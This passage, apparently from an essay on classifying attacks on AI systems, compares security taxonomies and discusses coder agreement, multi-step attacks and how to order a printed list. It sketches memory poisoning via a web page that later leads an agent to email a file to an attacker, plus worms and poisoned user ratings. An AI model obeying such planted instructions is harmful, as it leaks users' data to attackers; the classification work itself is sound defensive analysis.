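The obvious solution is to record several axes and let readers sort by whichever one they need. Natanzi and Tang do this with five fields: 8 stages, 8 security objectives, 10 attacker capabilities, 12 mechanisms and 11 types of defence. The first four fields alone allow 7,680 combinations, most of which will be empty, and many will make no sense. The table of ten attacks has four stages of entry, five channels and three altered states, which allow 60 combinations, and the ten attacks fill nine of them.

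More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. If two people agree 90 per cent of the time on each field, and their disagreements are independent, they will give identical codes 73 per cent of the time with three fields and 59 per cent of the time with five. A company reporting an incident may also have to leave fields blank because, for example, it has just found a false memory and doesn't know how it got there.

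Another difficulty is that real attacks have several steps. Howard and Longstaff criticized Landwehr and colleagues' scheme on this point, because an attacker who uses several methods would fall into several categories. The criticism is a little unfair, since the scheme was designed for individual flaws rather than whole attacks. Howard and Longstaff themselves expected that its creators would want each part of an attack classified separately.

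Their own solution describes an attack as a chain, in which the attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, performs an action on a target and gets an unauthorised result. Their lists for those five parts allow 9,240 combinations. The order shows how one part leads to the next, which is an advantage over a set of unconnected fields.

The same approach would work for AI. Suppose a web page plants an instruction in an agent's memory, and a week later the agent retrieves the memory and emails a file to the attacker. In the first step, the instruction enters through the public web during use and changes stored text. In the second, the stored text enters the context and leads to the email. Coding the steps separately avoids having to choose between "public web" and "memory" as the channel for the whole attack. But it takes twice as much work, and coders would need some way to record repeated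 steps for a worm that spreads through a hundred mailboxes.

Readers can sort a database of attacks by any column, but a printed list needs a fixed order, and the best one depends on who will use it. A company that runs a finished model should sort first by channel, because most of the attacks it can intercept enter during use, and sorting by stage would put them all in one group. A laboratory planning a training run has more reason to start with stage, since pretraining and fine-tuning need different checks and cost different amounts to repair.

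A list for both could first divide attacks into two broad stages, by whether the attacker's material was already in place when this version of the system went into use. It was for attacks 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, but not for the rest. Sorting each group by channel then leaves four tied pairs, the same number as recording the full stage of entry and channel. Recording the altered state as well would separate three of them. The version matters because a company may retrain its model on users' ratings, and a false rating that arrives while one version is in use will already be in place when the next is released.
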